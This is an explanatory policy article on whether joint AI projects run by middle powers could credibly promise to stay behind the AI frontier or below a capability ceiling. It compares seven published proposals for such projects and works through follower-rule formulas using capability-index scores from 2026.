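# Joint AI projects by middle powers that promise to stay behind the frontier or below a capability limit

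## What it would mean for a joint AI project to limit itself

A joint AI project is a development programme that several governments fund and govern together. Researchers, think tanks and some politicians have proposed one for the middle powers, which have substantial AI talent, money or industry but cannot match the United States or China alone. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a version of the idea at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He invited countries such as India, Brazil and Canada, along with the Gulf states, to pool computing power and investment, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. Interfax's *Макрон предостерег от монополии США и Китая на ИИ* adds that he wanted the coalition to build an advanced open-source model.

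The members of a joint AI project would have to choose how advanced to make their AI. They could aim for the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. They could follow the frontier at a distance. Or they could build up to a fixed level of capability and stop there, however far the leading developers had gone. Governments that promise to stay behind the frontier or stop at a fixed level adopt a self-limit, which is a restriction that a project's members place on their own AI. It is unclear whether other states would believe such a promise, and whether a project that kept it would still repay its cost.

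### Who the middle powers are and why they would pool

Lists of middle powers vary. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) focuses on Europe, Japan and South Korea. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), instead uses the term "AI bridge powers", which it defines as having significant research talent, data and computing infrastructure but too little scale to sustain frontier development independently. In 2024, the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models, while the rest of the world released 13, by the European Council on Foreign Relations' count.

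Training a frontier model takes three inputs. The most expensive is compute, the calculations that thousands of specialised chips perform while a model learns from its data. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. They project that the cost of the leading cluster, the linked set of chips used for such runs, will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. Both projections extend past growth, 2.4 times a year for runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and the researchers warn readers to treat them with caution. They may well be too low. Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026, while the projection for that year is $1.15 billion. The figures also exclude salaries and cover only one run and one cluster, though a leading developer may pay for several of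 each in a year.

Talent is the second input, and the middle powers look stronger there. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 work in or originally came from countries other than the United States and China. That number somewhat overstates the middle powers' strength, because it includes people who left long ago for American laboratories and whom a joint project would have to win back. The third input is data. Most of what developers need is public text, but they also pay experts to write and label examples, which are expensive and usually kept private.

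The economic argument for pooling is that countries can split the cost of training a model, which is the same however many of them use the result. Ten states that split a $6.6 billion training run equally would pay $660 million each, and each would have the whole model. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country would pay roughly in proportion to its own users whether or not it joined a project.

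There is also a political argument, which events in 2026 strengthened. In June a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings reports that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

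None of this makes a joint frontier project the obvious response. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other states, or hedge by using AI from several countries. A joint project is a way of sharing sovereignty, and it is among the most expensive things a government could do under any of the four approaches.

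### The starting position

The most quoted figures on who holds the world's AI compute come from the Oxford Martin memo, which in November 2025 put the United States' share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a newer estimate in an explorer of chip imports on its page *Geopolitics of AI*.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Others |
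|---|---|---|---|
| Share of global AI compute capacity (Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) | about 75% | 15% | EU: 5% |
| AI chips in October 2025, converted to the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s (Abecassis and colleagues) | 1,079,000 | 231,000 | G7 without the US: 79,000 |
| Share of AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | all other countries: about 18%, by subtraction |

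The older American and Chinese shares trace back to a dataset described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), and Epoch AI dates them to May 2025, half a year before the memo came out. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI has since retired it, though it believed the distribution between countries was broadly representative. The chip counts are much less complete than the percentages suggest. The three counts in the table add up to about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) put the global total at 17.1 million.

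Epoch's newer estimate uses a different method, based on customs records and domestic production data, so the drop from 75% to 72% is not evidence of an American decline. The American share is probably rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's data and is a weaker source than Epoch, puts the US share of new AI compute at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The explorer's headline figures include no EU share. For Europe as a whole, the *Compute Forecast* from the scenario project Europe 2031 uses a figure of around 5% in 2031, which would mean that everything Europe now plans to build only maintains its current share.

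Even 5% overstates the compute a joint project could use. Pilz and colleagues point out that customers rent much of this capacity remotely, so a cluster's users may be elsewhere. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of the chips in Europe may be theirs. The middle powers also buy most of their advanced chips from American firms. Japan's Noetra initiative, which is developing models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings notes that this leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction.

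Spending figures support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public funds. It hopes private investors will add €20 billion or more. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend on capital in 2026 alone.

However, a joint project would have to match only one developer, not a whole country, and Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to companies and uses outside the leading laboratories. The gap is therefore smaller than the national shares imply, at least for now. Epoch also expects that the top laboratories may capture a much larger part of the total within a few years.

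### Relative, absolute and kind-based limits

A self-limit is a promise about what a project's members would do if they could go further. They give something up only when they have the chips, people and know-how to go further and hold back. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the project is holding back or is unable to advance, because a project in this position might trail the leaders for years without having promised anything.

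A limit set relative to the frontier is called a follower rule here. The project may not exceed the capability the frontier had reached a set time earlier, or it must stay a set margin below the frontier. Either way, the limit rises as the frontier advances. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and the project reaching it.

A capability ceiling bars the project from building systems above a fixed threshold, wherever the frontier is. The threshold might be a maximum number of calculations in training (a compute cap) or a level of skill in a field such as cyberattack or biological weapons at which a system would pose severe risk (a dangerous-capability threshold).

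To state the difference exactly, let F(t) be the frontier's capability at time t and P(t) the project's, and assume for simplicity that one scale can measure both.

- Follower rule with a lag of L: P(t) ≤ F(t − L)
- Follower rule with a margin of m: P(t) ≤ F(t) − m
- Capability ceiling at C: P(t) ≤ C

The three limits work differently when the leaders change pace. A ceiling stays the same whether they stall or speed up. Under a one-year lag, the project would be allowed to match the leaders a year after they stalled, whereas under a fixed margin it would always have to stay below them. If the leaders sped up instead, the same one-year lag would mean a growing gap in ability.

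A follower rule and a ceiling protect against different things. If a leading developer builds a system that can design a biological weapon, a follower rule with a one-year lag allows the joint project to build one too, a year later. A low enough ceiling would forbid that. But a ceiling above today's frontier would allow the project to overtake every other developer without breaking its promise. Members who worried about both could adopt both rules, so that the project's capability could never exceed the ceiling or the frontier's level a year earlier, whichever was lower. At first, the lag would hold the project back. Once the frontier's level a year earlier had passed the ceiling, the ceiling would become the limit, and the project would fall further behind for as long as the frontier kept advancing.

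Members could also rule out a kind of system rather than a level of capability, for instance autonomous agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools without a person approving each step. A project under this rule could still build the world's best model for answering scientific questions, provided that the model only answered them. The difficulty is that other developers can often turn such a model into an agent by writing some software around it.

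### Why members might want a limit, and why many would refuse

One reason for a joint project to limit itself is that a third contender close to the frontier might push the American and Chinese front-runners to move faster, leaving them less time for safety work. Another is that the project might itself build something dangerous.

Governments that might join such a project have already shown that they share the concern behind it. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier AI models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories as arguably middle powers. Canada signed, and shortly afterwards its AI minister called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it. A government that wants to do both has an obvious use for a project that builds powerful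 AI within set limits.

One objection is that staying behind the frontier may defeat the project's purpose. Abecassis and colleagues accept that a partnership can have influence without dominating the frontier, but they argue that only frontier-competitive models would protect its members from being dependent on foreign AI or weak without it.

### Four tests for a self-limit

A promise to stay behind or below has to pass four tests before it is worth making.

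1. Can the members define the limit? "One year behind the frontier" means little until they have agreed whose systems count as the frontier, whether unreleased ones are included, and which measurements settle the matter. A ceiling needs no view of anyone else's systems, but somebody still has to fix a threshold and a way of telling when a model has crossed it.

2. Is the limited project useful? The comparison is with what members could have without it, by paying for access to American models or by running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Much depends on what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium": how far the leading models outperform those that anyone can get free or at low cost. Where the premium is small, a project that stays behind gives up little, but it may also offer little that its members could not get more cheaply elsewhere.

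3. Can outsiders check it? Washington and Beijing have no reason to take the members' word, and neither do the leading companies. They would need evidence about what the project has trained and what its models can do. The members, for their part, would want to supply it without giving away their methods or their security arrangements.

4. Will it last? The members would make the promise early, when it costs them almost nothing, and would have to keep it later under other governments and perhaps in a crisis. A state that lost access to American models as abruptly as many users did in June 2026 would have a strong reason to reopen the rule. American and Chinese developers can foresee this, and they will discount the promise accordingly unless something binds the members to it.

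If the members set a ceiling far below the frontier, rivals would have little to fear from small violations, but the members would have few benefits to show their taxpayers. If they set it just short of the most dangerous capabilities, the project could be very valuable, but even a modest breach would matter, and inspectors would have to measure capability more precisely.

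## What current proposals say about distance from the frontier

Researchers have published at least seven detailed proposals for joint AI projects since 2023, and all of them specify how advanced the project's AI should be compared with everyone else's. None suggests keeping the project a set distance, such as a year, behind the leading developers. Some include capability ceilings, but these mostly apply to developers outside the project.

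Three of the proposals are for middle powers acting without the United States. Abecassis and colleagues want them to build frontier models together. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, design a research institution for the EU and partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The report, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, takes its name from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, works out what a coalition of liberal democracies would need to build its own frontier laboratory.

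The other four proposals would concentrate the most advanced work in a single project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* a civilian project that a growing group of companies and countries would join. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an organisation that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go furthest by making their consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced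 AI. Middle powers could join any of the four, but under Belfield's and Forethought's plans they would be junior partners of the United States.

| Proposal | Target relative to the frontier | Threshold or stop rule | Who decides on scaling | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Reach it, then keep up or overtake | None | Appointed leaders, under oversight by member states | No total, only figures for single training runs and clusters |
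| Petropoulos and colleagues | Become able to advance it "one day" | Thresholds that tighten security, release and oversight | Board of member states, for major steps | €30–35 billion over the first three years |
| Leicht | Match it within about two years | None | Company-style leadership | About $500 billion over four years |
| Belfield | Clear lead over all rivals | Funding in stages, each dependent on the last | US government, after consulting allies | Hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030 |
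| Brundage | Far ahead, eventually well beyond human level | Milestones and risk thresholds, left for members to agree | Voting rules left open | — |
| Forethought | Decisively ahead | Scaling policy, not yet written; approval for outside training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Weighted vote, with 52% for the United States | No total |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Start at the existing level, advance only after proof of safety | Stop without proof; ban on outside training above about 10²⁴ FLOP | The consortium, under a treaty | — |

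### Three plans without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership's models to be at or near the frontier. They write that the partnership should "reach and then track or even surpass the AI frontier". They later say it "need not dominate the frontier", but they aren't offering to stay behind it. If the partnership fell short, its members would still have brought researchers home, collected good datasets and built useful infrastructure, which the proposal treats only as consolations.

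The memo by Abecassis and colleagues mentions dangerous-capability thresholds only in connection with other developers' models. The most advanced closed models have reportedly passed levels that worry national security agencies, so governments may stop similar models from reaching the public. Abecassis and colleagues give this as another reason for the middle powers to build their own. They make responsible development a strategic goal, partly because it would attract researchers, but they don't name a point at which the partnership would refuse to train a more capable model. They say little about governance except that decisions should be fast and that appointed leaders should run the work while member states oversee them.

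Leicht argues that a sovereign project is not a worthwhile answer to dependence on the United States unless it produces a frontier model. He expects a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first computing clusters starting up. A frontier model might follow about two years after the project's launch. The project would therefore start behind the frontier, but he treats this as a stage to get through as quickly as possible.

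He is also the only one to break down the cost of matching the frontier in any detail.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Spending to keep political support, such as electricity subsidies and payments to people who lose out | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American laboratories | $65 billion |
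| Rented chips and requisitioned public supercomputers, until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying roughly half of the middle powers' existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements and power plants | $10 billion |
| Energy running costs | $3 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to $486–511 billion. Leicht warns that his numbers might be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. He says some readers can take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea would never work, and he ends by predicting that none of it will happen. The $500 billion is best read as an informed guess at the price of parity, since no government has proposed to spend it. The allowance for political support is larger than the whole staff budget, which shows that he expects the members' commitment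 to be fragile.

Leicht would run the project like a private company, led by a founding group of about seven people. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a senior official who helps ministers and the project's leaders understand each other. The czars would warn the leaders when they were close to doing something governments would not accept, and warn governments when they were holding up progress. The czars would have no role in the technical work and no power to stop a training run. As the main funders and owners, governments could presumably still withhold money, but Leicht wants them to commit most of it in advance so that none can easily leave.

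Petropoulos and colleagues set a longer-term goal, an institution that could "one day" advance the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems. They accept that it may not do so at first. It would start behind the frontier but would not promise to stay there. From the first day, it should improve Europe's competitiveness and security through research on reliable AI and larger models built with the results, as well as through applications and hardware. At least 25% of its spending on compute and staff would go to foundational research, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model.

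One of their principles for choosing research is that programmes should take on problems that universities, companies and other bodies are unlikely to pursue without the institution. This fits badly with following the frontier, because rebuilding last year's frontier model would fail that test if the new model offered nothing except European ownership. Their plans do include large general-purpose models, but for sectors that need unusual levels of trust and transparency. The institution would try to distinguish itself by the kind of AI it built, whatever its distance from the frontier.

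Petropoulos and colleagues propose a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, or roughly €10–12 billion a year, while Leicht proposes $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Some of this tenfold difference reflects when they wrote. Petropoulos and colleagues published in early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced strong models with relatively few resources, and they concluded that the richest developer would not automatically win. Leicht, writing in June 2026, calls the low training costs quoted for Chinese models wildly misleading, because they leave out the experiments that precede a final training run and the coding agents that a laboratory runs for its own researchers. The rest reflects ambition, because Leicht's project would need about as much compute as a major American laboratory now plans to build.

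Neither figure estimates the cost of a project that intends to stay behind the frontier, and none of the other proposals includes such an estimate. The European budget comes closest, since it would pay for an institution that starts behind the leaders. But it covers only three years, and a project under a follower rule would have to keep spending for as long as the frontier kept moving.

### Whether the European boards could halt scaling

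Of these three plans, only the one by Petropoulos and colleagues describes bodies that might prevent the project from training a more capable model. Two expert boards would oversee the institution and report to a Member Representative Board, with one political representative from each country.

The Mission Alignment Board would audit strategic matters, publish parts of its findings and advise on the choice of research programmes, but it would have no say over individual training runs. It could also draft changes to the institution's governance, which would need approval from both the Member Representative Board and the Executive Director.

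The Scaling and Deployment Board comes closer to being able to slow or stop development. Its members, who would be independent of the Executive Director, would recommend whether to scale up a programme or release a model. They would help write a Safety and Security Framework and audit the institution's compliance with it. They and the Director of Security, whom the Executive Director can dismiss, would share responsibility for daily compliance. If a training run complied with the framework, the board could only advise against it.

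Member governments could refuse further scaling through the Member Representative Board, which approves "significant scaling and dissemination decisions". Major decisions would need a supermajority, with votes weighted partly by how much each country had invested. If significant scaling counts as a major decision, this would be a fairly strong check, because a minority of members with enough votes could hold the project at its existing level.

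However, the proposal has two gaps that would matter in a dispute. It does not define "significant", so management and governments could disagree over whether a run with, say, three times as much compute needs approval. It also describes the decisions that reach the governments as ones "proposed by the Scaling and Deployment Board". If every large step must start with such a proposal, the experts could block a step by not proposing it, which seems to conflict with their advisory role elsewhere in the plan.

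The framework's thresholds would not stop the institution from training more capable models either, but they would tighten the conditions. When a model passed a set level of skill in synthetic biology, for example, the institution would add monitoring and better protection against theft. It would also restrict release in stages, publishing its models openly at first, then licensing riskier ones to qualified firms, and finally running the most dangerous on its own systems and selling access. A separate Responsible Governance Plan would set triggers for new oversight bodies or stricter vetting of staff.

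Members could add a capability ceiling to this structure without redesigning it. They would have to set a threshold beyond which training ends and decide what majority could lift the rule. A rule to stay behind the frontier would need more work, because nothing in the framework refers to what other developers can do.

### One project ahead of everyone else

Belfield, Brundage and Forethought all want their project to have a large lead for the sake of safety. They argue that a developer far ahead of its rivals can spend months on testing and still be first, while one with rivals close behind would risk losing its lead by pausing. Forethought would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. It concedes that this would bring AGI sooner, but accepts that because the project's leaders would be better able to stop and start development.

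Belfield's partnership would build its lead in steps. The members would agree on a pilot, buy the next generation of AI chips and train a frontier model. If the pilot succeeded, they would repeat the process with newer chips and a bigger cluster, deciding roughly every one to two years whether to continue. By 2030 the largest run might use 10²⁹ FLOP, in a data centre that draws as much power as a city of a million people. Belfield compares the cost with that of the F-35 fighter jet's initial development, which he puts at $400 billion. The United States also leads that project and shares its cost with allies.

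These funding rounds give members regular chances to stop, but Belfield sets no capability level at which they should stop. He would have them continue if the previous stage succeeded. The partnership would assess risks and test models before, during and after training, with the US government as the main decision-maker. Allies could raise concerns or leave, but they would probably have no vote.

Under Belfield's proposal, chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else. Licensed companies in member states would receive those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Private companies would not be forbidden from training frontier models, but those outside the partnership would work about one chip generation behind. Of the seven proposals, this supply restriction comes closest to keeping a developer a set distance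 from the frontier. However, the lagging developers would not have promised to stay behind, and they would catch up if they found another source of chips.

Brundage emphasizes the order of the work more. Members would first secure their chips and data centres against theft, even by states, then pool safety research and agree on a plan for scaling, and only then combine their resources to build AI "well beyond human levels". The scaling plan would contain risk thresholds and milestones, such as a full round of tests whenever compute had grown by a certain factor, but he doesn't specify the numbers. As an example of what the public should debate, he asks whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in return for the next level of capability.

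He also identifies a weakness that any joint stop rule would share. A member with a secret project could vote to slow the joint one and use the time to catch up. He suggests giving some decisions to randomly selected people, who would have no stake in a rival effort. In a middle-power project, the same problem could arise with a member that had a strong national AI company or a private deal with Washington.

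Forethought's draft is much more exact about votes. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founding members would share 15%, and countries that keep the rules would hold 10%. Other investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could win any simple-majority vote alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes.

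The list of major decisions does not include starting a larger training run. The project would follow a "responsible scaling policy" approved by two-thirds of the votes, but the draft does not say what would be in it. Anything the policy left open would presumably be decided by a simple majority, and so by the United States. Forethought's summary says that major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would let any four of the nine suggested founders block one, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out. Without it, the United States could find the votes it needed among later investors, and the other founders' combined 15% would be too small to block anything.

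Forethought also proposes installing kill switches in the project's data centres and giving the leaders of every founding member access to them. The switches are meant to prevent the United States from seizing the machines once AGI exists, but in principle a member government could also use one to stop a training run it thought too dangerous.

### Limits on everyone else

Two of the single-project plans would cap the compute that others could use for training. Forethought's plan would let members train above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with the project's approval, and with oversight to check that the resulting AI could not meaningfully automate AI research. Non-members that trained above the cap without permission would lose access to AI-related trade. A middle-power project in a country that had signed the treaty would therefore face a compute limit set by an organisation in which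 the United States held most of the votes.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times lower than Forethought's 10²⁷. Belfield estimates that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022. The lower limit would have barred anyone outside the consortium from training a model like GPT-4, although GPT-4 was already in public use. Forethought's limit is far more permissive. In 2024, Belfield expected frontier training runs to reach it only in the second half of the decade. Both plans allow for changes. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower their limit over time, as better algorithms let developers achieve more with less compute.

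To enforce the moratorium, signatory states would track advanced chips, restrict exports to countries that did not join, and require cloud companies to block larger runs. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the idea and adds a global compute cap so that the consortium would not have to race. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. No such agreement exists, so for now the middle powers have to decide what to do while the leading companies face no cap.

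The MAGIC proposal is the most useful of the seven for anyone drafting a joint project's limits on itself, because it sets such limits. The consortium would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If that worked, it would slowly build more capable models; otherwise, it would stop and wait for new evidence or a scientific breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow systems for particular scientific tasks, such as medical research, and it would turn to powerful general-purpose AI only after judging its systems safe enough.

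This is a capability ceiling that rises when there is enough evidence of safety. How high it would rise depends on what counts as proof. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the safer kinds of AI they have in mind are a theoretical possibility with little empirical evidence behind them. If the consortium took "provably safe" literally, it might never get past its starting level. If it accepted weaker evidence, how firmly the ceiling held would depend on the people judging that evidence.

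### Why nobody proposes to follow

A follower rule would make no sense for the single-project plans, because a project can follow only if somebody else leads, and these plans would remove or absorb any other leader. In the notation used earlier, a rule with a lag of L requires P(t) ≤ F(t − L). When the project is the frontier, F and P are the same, so the rule becomes P(t) ≤ P(t − L). The project could then never exceed its own earlier level, so it could not advance.

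A promise to stay behind the frontier would conflict with the purpose of the projects that Abecassis and colleagues and Leicht propose, since neither thinks a model behind the frontier would protect members from losing access to American AI. Both proposals also rely on ambition to recruit researchers. Abecassis and colleagues would offer leading-edge work, and Leicht would offer an interesting challenge, a mission and very high pay. A government that announced its laboratory would never lead might have to offer more money or find people who preferred the restraint. Such people may exist, since Abecassis and colleagues report growing concern among leading researchers about how companies develop frontier AI.

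Middle powers also have a diplomatic reason to avoid a self-limit. Belfield and Forethought both treat a middle-power frontier project as a threat that could persuade the United States to share control. Belfield calls a joint project without the Americans a second-best option, and sees much of its value in the leverage it would give allies seeking a place in a US-led one. Forethought adds that such countries could threaten to cut corners on safety or to sell their models to China. These threats depend on Washington believing that the middle powers could and would compete, so a binding promise to stay a year behind would remove most of that leverage.

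Forethought's list also suggests that countries outside the United States could buy as many AI chips as possible and declare that they would use them only in an international AGI project. Unlike with the other items, these countries would be holding back capacity they really had, and the offer to contribute it would give the United States a reason to negotiate. Forethought gives the idea one sentence and says that many of the demands on its list look unlikely today. The plan would also be expensive, because AI chips lose value quickly and the members would pay for them whether or not the United States ever agreed.

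## How a follower rule would work and what it would do to the race

None of the seven proposals includes a follower rule, so there is no agreed wording to start from. Microsoft has described a similar "off-frontier" strategy for its own models, but a company can change its strategy at any time. Governments that want other states to rely on their promise need a rule precise enough for outsiders to detect violations.

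The rule can keep the project behind the frontier by a time lag L, so that P(t) ≤ F(t − L), or by a fixed capability margin m, so that P(t) ≤ F(t) − m. P is again the project's capability and F is the frontier's. The right-hand side of each formula is the project's allowance, the highest capability it may have on a given day.

F(t) should be the highest level that any developer's model has reached by time t, so that it never falls. If members counted only models that were still available, Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 would have lowered the allowance, and a project could have broken its promise without doing anything. P(t) should cover every model the project has trained, including unreleased ones. Otherwise the members could build a frontier model, keep it to themselves and still claim to be following.

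### A worked example

Members need a scale before they can apply either formula. The best candidate so far is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from models' scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks. Models are often tested on different benchmarks, so Epoch can't simply average their scores. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the results at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about half marks on it, and more capable models should score higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses this approach to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations.

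Epoch AI set the index's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. It says scores are meaningful only for comparing models. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

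On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 167. The table shows what each rule would have allowed on that day. According to Epoch, the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the margins of 7 and 14 points equal half a year and a year of progress.

| Rule | Model that sets the allowance | Allowance | Distance below GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
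| Six-month lag | GPT-5.3 Codex, the record on 3 March 2026 | 156.2 | about 11 points |
| Twelve-month lag | GPT-5, the record on 3 September 2025 | 150.0 | 17 points |
| Margin of 7 points | GPT-6 Astra | 160 | 7 points |
| Margin of 14 points | GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 points |

Two days later, the six-month allowance would have jumped to 158.6, because GPT-5.4 Pro had taken the record on 5 March. Records rise in steps, so the gap in points varies even when the lag in time is constant. On 2 September, when Claude Fable 5 still held the record at 162.5, a project at its six-month limit would have been about 6 points behind, but a day later it would have been 11 points behind.

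The time lag gives members notice. From the day GPT-6 Astra came out, members of a project with a six-month lag would have known that they would be allowed to match it on 3 March 2027, and they could have planned their training runs around that date. With a 7-point margin, the allowance would have risen immediately from 155.5 to 160, and members could not have known the size of the jump in advance.

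A lag also becomes stricter when progress speeds up. Before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the record on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year. A twelve-month lag would then have meant a gap of about 6 points, compared with 14 at the later speed. By Epoch's rough conversion, a 6-point gap means the leaders' models can handle tasks a little over twice as long as the follower's can, and a 14-point gap means tasks about seven times as long. The conversion dates from the index's launch and may no longer hold, but faster progress clearly widens the gap. Members who agreed in 2024 to stay a year behind would have ended up much further behind in capability than they expected.

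### Choosing and fixing the yardstick

Epoch re-estimates its scores as it adds models and benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 points in its September 2026 table and 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Another edition puts GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.9. These differences between editions are less than a point, but a project with a model at 158.2 on 5 September would have kept its promise under one edition and broken it under the other.

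The uncertainty around each score matters more. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3, a level the frontier had passed about four and a half months earlier, on 5 March. However, Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag was seven months if the true score is at the bottom of that range, and under three months if it is at the top. If Moonshot had promised to stay six months behind, nobody could have told from this score whether it had kept its promise, though better testing might narrow the range.

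Other indices have changed more abruptly. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in a week in September 2026, adding harder tests and dropping one that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 66 points to 53 and GPT-6 Astra from 61 to 53, so the five-point gap between them disappeared although neither model had changed.

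The members could avoid some of this by naming specific models in the rule. For instance, they could agree that on a given date the project's best model may not beat GPT-5.3 Codex on a fixed set of tests. Epoch's rescaling would then not affect the limit. But the members would still need to agree on the tests and keep access to old models, which their developers may withdraw.

### What happens when the leaders pause

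Suppose the leaders had paused on 3 September 2026 with the record at 167, perhaps to allow more time for safety work. Under a six-month lag, the project's allowance would have kept rising, to 161.7 on 23 October, 162.5 on 9 December and 167 on 3 March 2027. From then on, the project could have stayed level with the leaders until they resumed. A 10-point margin would have held the project at 157 throughout the pause.

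This weakens the leaders' reason to pause. A company considering a year of safety work would worry that, after six months, its customers might get an equally capable model elsewhere. A government that valued its national lead would share that worry.

But the project could not overtake the leaders. Once they resumed and set a new record, the project would have to wait another six months to match it, whereas a rival without a self-limit could use the pause to go ahead. With a time lag, a long pause therefore hurts the leaders more than if the project did not exist, but less than if it were an ordinary competitor.

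A fixed margin avoids the problem, though it holds the project back even if the frontier has stalled for technical reasons and there is no longer much of a race to ease. Members who mainly wanted to protect a pause could combine the two:

P(t) ≤ min{F(t − L), F(t) − m}

The project then has to obey whichever limit is lower. That will usually be the lag while the leaders advance quickly, and it will be the margin when they slow down or stop.

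### What a follower could still build

A follower rule delays dangerous capabilities without ruling them out. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The company judged that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It was the first model at that self-improvement level that OpenAI had released outside the company, according to an assessment quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the newsletter author thezvi. Under a twelve-month lag, a project could build a model with the same abilities from 17 November 2027.

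Software companies could use the year's delay to repair the flaws that such models find, and the project could learn which of OpenAI's safeguards had failed. But the rule doesn't require either, so the project could build such a model in November 2027 even if nobody had worked out how to contain one by then.

A follower project could also get ahead in one field while remaining behind on average. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the use of one axis and splits ability into four skills. Two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tied on the revised Artificial Analysis index, but Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* puts Astra ahead by 41% to 31% on a test of business automation. Fable leads by 65% to 57% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis ranking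 in November 2026 but scored 51.4% on the automation test, below the 53.9% scored by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

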